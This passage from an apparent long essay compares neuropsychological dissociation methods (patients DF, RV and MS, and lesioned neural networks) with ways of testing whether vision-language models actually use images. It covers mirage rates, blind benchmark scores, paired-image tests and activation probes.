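Neuropsychologists call a dissociation classical when the patient performs normally on one task and is impaired on the other, and strong when the patient is impaired on both but much more on one. Either way, researchers have to decide what counts as impaired, usually by comparing the patient with a small group of healthy controls.

John Crawford and David Howell adapted the t-test for this purpose. If the patient scores $x$, and $n$ controls have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, then

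$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}},$$

which one compares with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The square root allows for the fact that the controls' mean is itself only an estimate. With ten controls, a patient has to be about 1.92 standard deviations worse than average to count as impaired at the usual 5 per cent level. Someone who treated the controls' mean and standard deviation as exact would set the cutoff at 1.64, and would wrongly call between 7 and 8 per cent of healthy people impaired.

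A second test asks whether the gap between the patient's two scores is unusual. It converts each score to a number of control standard deviations from the control mean, $z_P$ for posting and $z_M$ for matching, and computes

$$t_D = \frac{z_P - z_M}{\sqrt{(2 - 2r)(n+1)/n}},$$

where $r$ now stands for the correlation between the controls' scores on the two tasks. If people who post well nearly always match well, $r$ is high, the denominator is small, and even a moderate gap is surprising. This formula follows a t distribution only roughly, and Crawford and Garthwaite published an improved version in 2005.

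All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten controls have a mean posting error of 5 degrees (standard deviation 1.5) and a mean matching error of 6 degrees (standard deviation 2), and the two errors have a correlation of 0.4. Ann, an imaginary patient, has a matching error of 30 degrees, so her t for matching is $(30-6)/(2 \times 1.049) = 11.4$. The table gives the results for her and two other imaginary patients, ignoring the sign of the difference. The cutoff for t is 1.83 for a single task and 2.26 for the difference, which could be in either direction.

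| Invented patient | Posting error | t for posting | Matching error | t for matching | t for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7° | 1.27 | 30° | 11.44 | 9.28 |
| Ben | 7.5° | 1.59 | 10° | 1.91 | 0.29 |
| Cara | 20° | 9.53 | 8° | 0.95 | 7.83 |

Ann and Cara together show a classical double dissociation, and their scores cross over. If Ann's posting error had been 9 degrees, her t for posting would have been 2.54 and her dissociation would have been strong instead of classical. The gap between her performance on the two tasks would still have been very large.

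Ben was slightly below average on both tasks, but his matching score fell just below the cutoff for impairment and his posting score just above it. A careless experimenter might therefore report a dissociation. To prevent this, Crawford and colleagues add a second test, which requires a significant difference between the tasks.

*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* goes further and argues that the difference is the only thing logically required. On this proposal, the patient's status on each separate task can be dropped from the definition, which makes real dissociations easier to detect.­

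Rossit and colleagues note that the later comparison with twenty controls only changed the label of DF's dissociation from classical to strong.

### Patient RV

Goodale, Meenan and colleagues (1994), in *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape*, described a real counterpart to DF. RV, a 55-year-old woman, had optic ataxia after strokes damaged both sides of her brain where the occipital and parietal lobes meet. Her reaching had partly recovered by the time they saw her. In a recognition test, she could name all 20 line drawings, whereas DF could name two.

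The experimenters cut twelve smooth, lopsided shapes out of thin wood, using templates from research on two-fingered robot hands. The shapes had no clear symmetry, so finding a stable grip required taking the whole outline into account. In one task, the women saw two shapes and said whether they were the same. RV was right 90 per cent of the time when matching shapes faced the same way and 80 per cent when one was turned, but DF could not do the task. In the other task, the women wore inked thimbles and picked up a shape with finger and thumb. The experimenters measured how far the line between the two contact points passed from the shape's centre of mass. DF's grips were much like a healthy woman's. RV's were significantly worse than both, and she often had to steady the shape after she touched it.

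Both patients in this crossover were tested on the same objects, which makes it better evidence than two patients from different laboratories. But the Crawford and Howell test could not be applied, because it needs a standard deviation from the controls and there was only one healthy control. That control made no mistakes in telling the shapes apart, so RV's 80 per cent may well have been a mild impairment, and DF's grasping of irregular shapes was not fully normal. We therefore can't be sure that either woman's dissociation is classical, but the crossover still holds because it depends on how the two compare with each other.

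### Were the patients tested in the same way?

Pisella, Rossetti and colleagues reject the double dissociation in *No double-dissociation between optic ataxia and visual agnosia* (2006). Their objection, as Rossit and colleagues explain it, is that the misreaching in optic ataxia is mostly confined to peripheral vision, while the evidence that these patients' perception is intact came mainly from things they looked at directly. DF's perception and actions had both been tested mainly in central vision.

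Much of the contrast between DF and patients with optic ataxia disappears when they are compared in the same part of the visual field. In central vision, DF has poor perception and fairly good actions, while a typical patient with optic ataxia is close to normal at both, so the dissociation is only a single one. In peripheral vision, patients with optic ataxia have trouble with perception as well as action, and in later experiments, DF's reaching was poor there too.

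Defenders of the double dissociation can partly answer this. It is still unclear whether the perceptual trouble in optic ataxia is a separate problem or results from difficulty directing attention to the affected side. RV also supports their case, because she and DF were tested with the same shapes on the same two tasks. But RV is only one patient, and her strokes were large, so I would not base the general claim about optic ataxia on her.

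Bin Zhao's *Acting on What You are Perceiving* raises a different problem, that DF acts accurately only in simple tasks. When she had to put her fingers into three holes in a disc, she did worse than the controls. With two holes, she turned her hand almost as accurately as they did, but she did not adjust the width of her grip to the distance between the holes. A dissociation between two tasks therefore does not automatically extend to "perception" and "action" in general.

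### Patient MS and the moving patch

Another patient, MS, gives reason to doubt that the division is between perception and action for every visual feature. He lost much of the ventral part of both hemispheres to encephalitis in 1970 and has severe object agnosia. In *A visual illusion that influences perception and action through the dorsal pathway* (2019), de la Malla, Brenner and colleagues tested how he processed speed.

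MS watched striped patches move across a large screen at 40 or 50 cm per second. The stripes also drifted inside each patch at 10 cm per second, with or against the patch's motion. Forward drift makes a patch look faster than it is, and backward drift makes it look slower. In one task MS said which of two patches moved faster, and in another he tried to tap a patch as it passed a fixed dot.

The illusion distorted both his speed judgements and his taps. If separate systems handled speed for perception and for action, it could have distorted the judgements and spared the taps. Reversing the drift changed the speed he reported by 14.6 cm per second on average. The experimenters assumed that people must predict roughly the last 100 milliseconds of the patch's path, so an error of that size should shift the tap by about 1.5 cm. His tapping errors roughly fitted such predictions, as did the controls'.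 In both tasks, his responses were also about twice as variable as those of a healthy woman of similar age.

De la Malla and colleagues conclude that the brain divides its work by visual attribute, with the dorsal pathway handling motion whatever the person uses it for. The result fits that view well, but because it is an association, it could also occur if the illusion arose early in vision, before the pathways separate, and then affected everything downstream. They reply that, even so, MS's badly damaged ventral pathway can hardly carry the effect to his judgements. That is a good reply for motion, but it doesn't change the evidence that DF has difficulty with tilt and shape, so a result for one feature is a poor guide to another.

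### Double dissociations without modules

Some critics accept the patients' scores but dispute the inference drawn from them. The best-known criticism is Plaut's (1995) *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Some of the network's connections ran forward from spelling towards meaning and produced a first approximation. Others ran in a loop and refined that approximation.

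As Davies describes the results, removing 20 per cent of the forward connections severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70 per cent of the clean-up loop's connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. A neuropsychologist who saw only the scores might have inferred separate modules for abstract and concrete words. The network had no such modules, since every connection helped with both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features in their meanings, so the network had learned to rely more on the clean-up loop for them.

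One can fairly reply that the scores did reveal two parts with different jobs, and that the mistake would be to name the parts after the tasks. This applies to DF, since Schenk is disputing what to call the damaged part when he suggests that she has lost the use of relations between objects and not perception as such.

Malharin and colleagues make the reply harder to defend. They trained ten versions of a simpler network, with two sets of connections, from different random starting points and made ten copies of each. Then they removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. So random damage to a single set of connections produced both patterns. Damage to the loop almost always hurt concrete words more.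 But these were differences in degree, and the experimenters counted any network that showed the less common pattern, however small the difference.

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett attribute such results to chance. The apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network were the two tails of a bell curve, and anyone who examines enough damaged networks will find a few extreme ones in each direction. The worry is reasonable, since neuropsychologists also tend to write about striking patients. But chance is not a very plausible explanation for DF, because her matching errors were many standard deviations from normal and her dissociation reappeared with new objects over decades. Someone who runs fifty models on thirty tasks and reports the most striking pair is much more likely to have found it by chance.

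Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, object that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation, a question they took up again in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Their objection is consistent with the proof above, which assumed that more of the resource never hurts. Caution is a simple exception, because it makes people more accurate but slower. If one task rewards speed and the other rewards accuracy, a hasty person will do better on the first and a cautious person on the second, although they differ only in caution.

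Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a stronger pattern, the reversed association, in which the scores on both tasks rise together across one pair of conditions, while across another pair one score rises and the other falls. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain why this works. If both scores depend on a single process $p$, and each score either always rises or always falls as $p$ increases, then a graph of one score against the other can only go up or only go down. Such a process can't produce a reversed association, because the graph would have to do both.

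They also found that a reversed association is evidence of more than one process, but that one process may still depend entirely on the other. Suppose that the second process is determined by the first, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$, and that a task score is $p_1 + p_2$. The score is then $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. Pairing this task with an ordinary one can produce a reversed association even though the two processes never vary independently.

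Shallice defended double dissociations only in a qualified form. A crossover rules out the explanation that two patients have different amounts of damage to the same resource, but other explanations remain. He pointed out that one patient might see well 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, while another has the reverse problem. This is a double dissociation, yet the patients have damage to different places in one continuous map. Chater makes a similar point with allergies. Some people react to prawns but not peanuts, and others to peanuts but not prawns, but it would be silly to infer that we have two digestive systems. He concludes that each case has to be judged on its merits, together with other evidence.

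For DF and RV, the other evidence includes the location of the damage. Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have lesions in different places, a condition that later neuropsychologists dropped. Davies argues that findings about lesion location can strengthen the case for one theory over another. DF's damage is mainly ventral and RV's is dorsal, as Goodale and Milner's theory predicts, but DF also has some dorsal damage, which weakens this evidence. Two partly separate uses of vision for shape still seem the best explanation of their results. The claim that a clean boundary separates a perception module from an action module would need much more support.

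### Control groups for models

Healthy controls in these experiments show how hard each task is for an intact system and how much intact systems differ from one another. A VLM has no obvious equivalent control group. Human volunteers can show that a task is possible and which tilts are difficult, but the spread of their scores is weak evidence of how much two ordinary VLMs would differ.

The closest equivalent to a control group is a set of models with the same design and training data, each trained from a different random start. Malharin and colleagues' ten networks are a small example. An altered model's score could be entered as $x$ in Crawford and Howell's formula, with the unaltered models as controls. Training such a set would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models, so an experimenter will usually have to compare an altered model with its own unaltered version. That comparison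 can show what the alteration did to this model, but not whether it would have the same effect on another.

Ten runs of one model resemble ten trials with one patient rather than ten controls, because the runs share all their weights and differ only in the random sampling that produces each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and that the average errors of separately trained models vary with a standard deviation of 6. An ordinary model could then have an error 6 degrees above average. Against ten runs of one average model, its t is $6/(3 \times 1.049) = 1.91$, and it counts as impaired. Against single runs of ten separately trained models, the expected standard deviation is $\sqrt{3^2 + 6^2} = 6.7$, so its t is about 0.85 and it does not count as impaired.

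Reducing the randomness in the model's answers makes the mistake worse. If the model gives the same answer every time, the standard deviation is zero and any difference looks infinitely significant. Repeated runs help measure one model precisely, just as Hesse and Schenk needed many trials to measure DF. Those runs give no information about other models or about photographs outside the test set.

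Suppose one VLM describes tilt well but points badly, while another company's VLM does the reverse. This is weaker evidence than DF and RV provide, because we have no reason to assume that the two models share the same design, as we assume DF's and RV's brains did before they were damaged. The models may have different encoders and different training data, and one company may have included more pointing exercises. The result would show that a system can learn either skill without being equally good at the other, but not that either model contains separate processes for the two.

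Two models with the same design can still divide a task differently between their parts. Davies describes a later simulation in which Plaut varied two training settings in a model of reading aloud. Depending on the settings, the route that bypassed meaning either learned to handle irregular words by itself or came to depend on the route through meaning. Damage to the route through meaning would then be harmless in one model and serious in another, even though their diagrams would look the same.

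Lesioning two copies of one trained model avoids most of these problems. The copies start with identical weights, so universality holds exactly, and subtractivity holds as long as nobody retrains them afterwards. If their scores cross over, the cause must be what the experimenter removed. Given Malharin and colleagues' results, the experimenter should still repeat each lesion many times, removing a different random set of connections each time, and report the whole spread of outcomes.

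Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association offers a cheaper option, since it compares conditions and does not require damage. Imagine a robot policy that can both state a slot's tilt and post a card through it. The experimenter shows it sharp or blurred pictures, each with a caption that gives the right or the wrong tilt. These scores are invented:

| Picture and caption | Correct statements | Successful posts |
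|---|---|---|
| Sharp, right caption | 95% | 90% |
| Blurred, wrong caption | 10% | 40% |
| Blurred, right caption | 90% | 40% |
| Sharp, wrong caption | 20% | 90% |

Both scores drop from the first row to the second. Between the bottom two rows, the statement score drops but the posting score rises. If seeing better never lowers either score, no single quantity such as "how well the model sees" could produce this pattern. But one of the processes behind these scores is plainly caption reading, so the table would not be evidence for two kinds of vision. To argue for two kinds of vision, the experimenter would have to produce a reversed association by changing only the picture.

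## Testing whether a description depends on the image

A VLM that describes pictures fluently without using them would have the reverse of DF's problem. A closer human parallel may be Anton syndrome, in which people blinded by damage to both sides of the brain deny their blindness or do not notice it. Their pupils may still react to light, as *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* notes, and they may describe scenes as if they could see them. According to *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, doctors become suspicious when these patients walk into walls, fall over furniture and describe objects that are not there. Their conversation alone could easily mislead an examiner who did not know what was in the room.

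The comparison is loose, though. These patients cannot see what is in front of them, while a VLM can usually process a picture, and the question is whether it did so for a particular answer. The patients also falsely believe that they can see, and a model's fluent description is poor evidence that it holds any such belief about itself. We can't borrow an explanation from neurology, because *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* reports that nobody knows why the patients deny their blindness. Blindness of this kind does not always lead to denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who could perceive only light after his first strokes and did not deny his loss of sight at the time.

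### Taking the picture away

The simplest test of a VLM is to ask about a picture that nobody has supplied. The no-image control goes like this:

1. Choose questions that ask about a picture.
2. Ask each one with its picture and record the answer.
3. In a new conversation, send exactly the same words without the picture, and do not mention that it is missing.
4. Count how often the model describes the missing picture instead of pointing out that there isn't one.
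5. If the questions have known answers, compare the model's accuracy with and without pictures.

The mirage rate is the count in step 4 divided by the total number of replies. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured it with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. None of the questions comes with a picture. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described one anyway more than 60 per cent of the time on average.

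The replies could be specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted ninety-eight people in a nonexistent crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. The diagnoses leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, which is worrying because a patient's photograph might fail to upload.

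The mirage rate depended heavily on the wording of the request, so it describes a model together with a prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most of the models had mirage rates of 90 to 100 per cent. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than direct access to the models did, but the rate rose again when the prompt included a line saying there was one attachment. That line was false, and the model may simply have relied on what the user said, but software often adds such lines automatically.

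Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each reply from its text alone. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller model the same instructions and compared its judgements with human labels for 420 replies. The smaller model flagged 96 per cent of the replies that people called mirages, but people agreed with just under half of its mirage labels. Most of the disagreement came from tests with the wrong picture, where the model often labelled an accurate description of that picture a mirage. It agreed well with people on blank pictures, so the problem is probably smaller for Phantom-0.

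Later work has found similar rates in other models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 57 and 75 per cent for 14 vision-language models. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten openly available models with blank or wrong pictures and found mirages in 45 to 88 per cent of replies. Within one model family, the rate fell from 45 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 28 per cent at 72 billion.

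### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training objective. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the picture and $A$ the answer, and let $H$ stand for entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best possible model that ignores pictures has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

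The right-hand side is the information the picture adds once the question is known. Suppose every picture shows the tilt of a slot clearly. If half the slots are horizontal and half vertical, the picture adds 1 bit. If 90 per cent are horizontal, it adds 0.47 bits, and if 99 per cent are horizontal, only 0.08. Ignoring the picture then increases a model's training loss very little.

Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing pictures, so training does not penalise any particular response to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model in effect fills in the picture that usually goes with such a question and answers about that. This would explain the medical mirages, because people tend to collect and ask about scans that show something wrong. But their derivation assumes that the model fills in a picture, and word patterns alone could produce the same mirages.

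### Benchmark scores without pictures

Most claims about how well VLMs see rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six visual benchmarks, with and without the pictures or videos, and calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

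These figures are somewhat inflated, because anyone can get some multiple-choice questions right by luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If the chance of a lucky guess is $c$, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)c$, so $k = (a-c)/(1-c)$. Dividing the value of $k$ without images by its value with them gives

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}.$$

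With four options, $c$ is 0.25. A model that scores 80 per cent with images and 60 per cent without them has an uncorrected score of 0.75 and a corrected score of $0.35/0.55 = 0.64$.

The correction can matter much more than this. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a small VLM in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. The uncorrected scores were 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse, and the corrected scores were 0.27 and 0.66. Without the correction, the two benchmarks looked almost equally easy to answer blind, but most of the blind accuracy on BLINK was due to chance.

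The corrected score becomes unreliable when accuracy with images is close to chance. The score is 0.6 when accuracy is 30 per cent with images and 28 per cent without, but it rises to 0.8 if accuracy without images is one percentage point higher.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test it beat the leading VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have learned the test questions beforehand.

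The comparison was somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because they were reading X-rays while the model used patterns it had learned from a huge number of similar questions. The result also doesn't show that the leading VLMs use the same patterns. But a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

Other benchmarks are much harder to solve without the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 tasks that people can solve at a glance, such as judging whether a car will fit between two parked ones. The model has to answer in its own words and satisfy every item on a marking list. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models tested, solved 53.6 per cent of the tasks with the pictures and videos and 6.6 per cent without them, which gives a mirage score of 0.12. It got only four tasks right on every one of its three blind attempts. Most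 of its blind successes were on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it.

Mirages may still be common despite the lower mirage scores since GPT-5. The tasks are harder to guess, which alone could account for most of the difference. Blind accuracy also doesn't count confident descriptions that are wrong, so a model could have a mirage score of 0.12 and still produce a mirage nearly every time.

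### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark builders have long tried to weed out questions that a model can answer without the picture. They often do this by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the picture without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it was more accurate when it wasn't told in 23 subjects, less accurate in five and equally accurate in two.

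They suggest that the model works in two ways. When it has been told the picture is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text of the question. When it proceeds as if a picture were there, it also uses subtler patterns, such as how benchmark writers tend to phrase the right option. I find this plausible but far from established. In the added instruction, they told the model that the picture was gone and asked for a guess and for reasons, and any of these could have changed its accuracy. They also made the comparison with only one model.

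Filtering with open guesses will miss some questions that can be answered without the image. MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the remaining 1,730 correctly without the pictures. Random guessing among four options would give about 430 correct answers.

Asadi and colleagues therefore propose B-Clean, which filters a benchmark for a particular group of models. Each model answers every question without the images and without being told that they are missing. The experimenter removes every question that at least one model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The experimenter can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and remove the questions it can answer.

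Applied to three models without the optional step, B-Clean kept 428 questions from MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 from MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, and 240 of 1,042 from MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. But the models probably answered many of the removed questions correctly by guessing. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right on $1 - (3/4)^3 \approx 58$ per cent of the questions. B-Clean removed 75 per cent of MMMU-Pro, so luck could account for much of the cut but not all.

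Ahmed and colleagues found the same problem with five other models. The B-Clean rule flagged 61 per cent of their multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70 per cent that random guessing would have flagged. Some models declined to answer or returned nothing, which lowered the figure. It would be better to ask each question several times, shuffling the options each time, and remove it only if a model keeps getting it right.

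B-Clean removes every question that any of the models answers correctly without the image, so a model that always gave the same answer with and without the image would score zero on the remaining questions. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent after this filtering, below the 20 per cent that random choice among five options would give. It may well have been repeating many of the wrong answers it gave without the images. On MMMU-Pro, all three models still scored between 67 and 73 per cent after filtering. None of them had answered these questions correctly without the images, so the images must have helped a great deal.

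### Blind answers and ignored pictures

A model may use a picture even when it could have answered correctly without it, so a mirage score of 0.75 does not show that the model ignores the picture three-quarters of the time. A doctor may be able to guess from a patient's story which bone is broken, and still look at the X-ray before answering. A model that gets 60 questions right without pictures and 80 right with them might use the picture for all 80 or for only 20 of them, and the accuracies would be the same in both cases. Asadi and colleagues accept this, and say that they do not claim models never use images.

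*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) includes tasks in which the text and the picture carry the same information, such as a mathematical function written as a formula and drawn as a curve. In one set of results, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 97.1 per cent of the time with both, 98.4 per cent with only the text and 85.5 per cent with only the picture. Its mirage score would be slightly above 1, even though it could get most of the answers from the picture alone. These figures do not show which source it used when it had both.

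A low mirage score can mislead too. A model trained to refuse whenever the picture is missing will score close to zero, but when given any picture, it may still answer from patterns learned in training rather than from what the picture shows. Ahmed and colleagues trained a VLM that behaved much like this, using ordinary examples plus blank pictures for which the right response was to decline. It produced no mirages on blank pictures, but when given the wrong picture, it still answered as if the picture were the right one 92 per cent of the time.

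Swapping in a wrong picture is therefore a harder test than removing the picture, and the most useful wrong picture is of the same kind as the right one. A photograph of a beach is easy to reject when the question is about a chest X-ray, but another patient's X-ray requires a closer look. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the same VLM to decline blank pictures and both kinds of wrong picture, the mirage rate fell to 0.4 per cent on blank pictures and 3.5 per cent on pictures from another field. On wrong pictures from the same field, it fell only from 37.5 to 24.4 per cent. The training also made the model refuse 15 per cent of valid pictures, up from 3 per cent, so a test should always include valid pictures and count the refusals.

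### Changing one visual fact

A swapped picture differs from the original in many ways. Changing only one fact in the picture, while keeping the question the same, is a better test of whether the model's answer about that fact depends on the image.

Ye and colleagues built such pairs from plots of labelled points. In one, the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is at $(-1, -1)$. In the second picture, the same point has moved to $(6, -1)$. It is still the lowest, but the answer is now 6 instead of $-1$. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so with $N$ pairs,

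$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{i,1}\,C_{i,2},$$

where $C_{i,1}$ and $C_{i,2}$ are 1 for a correct answer to the first and second picture of pair $i$, and 0 for a wrong one.

A model that always outputs its most probable answer without using the picture will give the same answer for both pictures in a pair. The correct answers differ, so at least one of its answers is wrong and its pair accuracy is exactly zero, however closely its probabilities match what usually appears in such pictures. A model that samples its answers at random can score above zero. With $k$ equally likely options, random guessing gets both pictures right in $1/k^2$ of pairs on average, which is 25 per cent for two options.

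Zhu, Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on 24 models in *VisualFLIP* (June 2026). They used 687 pairs of pictures that differ in a count, a visible property, a position or direction, or a rule such as the angle of a mirror. They also measured a collapse rate, which is the share of pairs where a model gave the same answer to both pictures, among those where it got at least one right. The table shows some of the results.

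| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |

The stronger models mostly change their answers when the picture changes, which would be very hard to explain if they relied on text alone. Both measures are necessary because a model can change its answers and still be wrong. Kimi K2.6 almost never repeated an answer, but it was often wrong about at least one of the pictures.

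Some models change their answers too readily. Zhu and colleagues tested for this by also editing parts of the picture that did not matter, matching the size of the relevant edits. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81 per cent of the relevant edits, but also after 40 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96 per cent of the relevant edits and 2 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Without the irrelevant edits, a tester could easily mistake GPT-5-mini's instability for attention to the evidence.

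It also matters whether the model sees the two pictures in separate conversations. When Zhu and colleagues showed them one after the other in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus stuck to its first answer 39 per cent of the time. In separate conversations its collapse rate had been 7 per cent. (The two rates use slightly different sets of pairs, so the comparison is rough.)

A model's answer may fail to change because the model did not detect the edit. Collapse was most common when the edit was small, which fits this explanation. The model may instead encode the change but still give the answer favoured by the language patterns it has learned. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate these causes. Editing a photograph may also leave traces that a model can react to, and they checked for these only by eye. Three-quarters of their pairs avoid this problem because a program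 drew both pictures from scratch.

The method also works for explanations. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test that erases an object from a picture, measures how far the model's prediction shifts and checks whether its explanation mentions that object. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) instead edits the visual evidence cited in the model's explanation. The answer need not change if other good evidence remains, so the scorer has to work out what a careful viewer would say about the edited picture.

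A model that passes a paired test uses the picture, but it may not have learned the skill from pictures. Ye and colleagues trained a small VLM on geometry problems with a grey rectangle in place of every diagram. When tested with the real diagrams, it improved about half as much as a model trained with them. They then trained a larger model on their plots, where the text gives no help. Its accuracy at finding and reading the right point in a crowded plot rose from 42.5 to 87.5 per cent, and training with grey rectangles produced almost none of that gain.

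### Looking for mirages inside the model

Behavioural tests need a second run with the picture missing or altered. It would be useful to detect from a single run that a model is answering without using the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by training probes on the internal activations of two open VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

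They first labelled the replies by asking each question with and without its picture. They labelled the with-picture reply "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, scoring above 0.7 out of 1 on a measure that compares which words the replies contain. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the picture, said that it could not see one or was unsure. They set aside cases where the model confidently described a missing picture but answered differently with the real one, since the change might be due to what the picture showed or just to the presence of a picture.

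A probe might learn to recognise certain topics or phrasings instead of mirages. To reduce this risk, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model reword each question four times, looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another did not, and trained probes on these matched pairs. Linear probes on the main sequence of activations running through the layers were right 65 to 75 per cent of the time for Ovis and 57 to 72 per cent for Qwen, depending on the benchmark, where chance is 50 per cent. A classifier that saw only the words of the replies was right 45 to 67 per cent of the time.

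The probes were most accurate, at up to 97 per cent, when they received the difference between the activations with and without the picture. I would be cautious about that figure, because a reply counts as non-mirage-like only if the model, when run without the picture, answered that it could not see one or was unsure. The activations without the picture may make such an answer easy to detect, in which case the probe is largely detecting the answer that determined the label. This version also needs a second run, so it loses the main advantage over a behavioural test.

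A more serious problem with the labels is that a model may give the same answer with and without a picture because it guessed well and the picture then confirmed the guess. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are only a stand-in. Some of the datasets were also tiny. Ovis had 18 matched examples on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, where the linear probe on one type of activation did slightly worse than the classifier given only words.

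Most interestingly, they propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In a text-prior mirage, the model answers from patterns in language without using any visual information, real or imagined. In a spurious-image mirage, the model builds internal representations like those a real picture would produce and answers from them. If they are right, rewriting benchmark questions to remove textual clues could reduce the first kind but would have little effect on the second.

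Mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. Another model classified 98 per cent of the VQA-RAD questions behind mirage-like replies as requiring the picture, compared with roughly half on the other two benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how the wording of a question changed the probability that Ovis assigned to the correct answer. On average, the wording lowered that probability on VQA-RAD and raised it on the other two benchmarks. They infer that the VQA-RAD mirages cannot come mainly from textual clues, and so probably involve spurious images.

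But VQA-RAD also differs in ways unrelated to imaginary pictures. Its questions are short, all concern radiology and often need only a yes or no, any of which could make the replies easier to classify. One of Ben-Levi and colleagues' own results also fits poorly with the proposal. If a mixture of two kinds of mirage makes detection harder, training a probe only on questions that seem to require the picture should improve accuracy, but on the other two benchmarks accuracy stayed around 58 per cent. They respond that the questions people think require a picture may not be the ones for which a model needs it.

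A causal intervention would be a much better test. If some pattern of activations acts as a spurious image, removing it should stop the model from describing the missing picture, and replacing it with the pattern from a different picture should change the description to match that picture. Neither change should have much effect on a text-prior mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues have not run this experiment, and they present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis.

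## Visual information that models encode but do not report

DF's hand followed the tilt of a slot, although she could neither describe nor match that tilt. The closest equivalent in a VLM would be a case where the image encoder represents a fact about the picture but the written answer gets it wrong. To find such a case, a researcher has to identify an error in the model's answer and then show that the encoder represented the correct information.

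### Clinical vision tests for three models

Clinicians examine vision with test batteries, sets of short tests that each focus on one ability. In the second half of 2024, vision researchers gave 51 tests from six batteries to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading VLMs at the time. Twenty-nine of the tests came from clinical batteries, including the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery, which includes comparisons of the length and orientation of lines. The other 22 came from a collection based on classic psychology experiments.

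The researchers scored each model as a clinician would score a patient. If healthy adults average $\mu$ on a test, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then a score $x$ counts as a clinically significant deficit when

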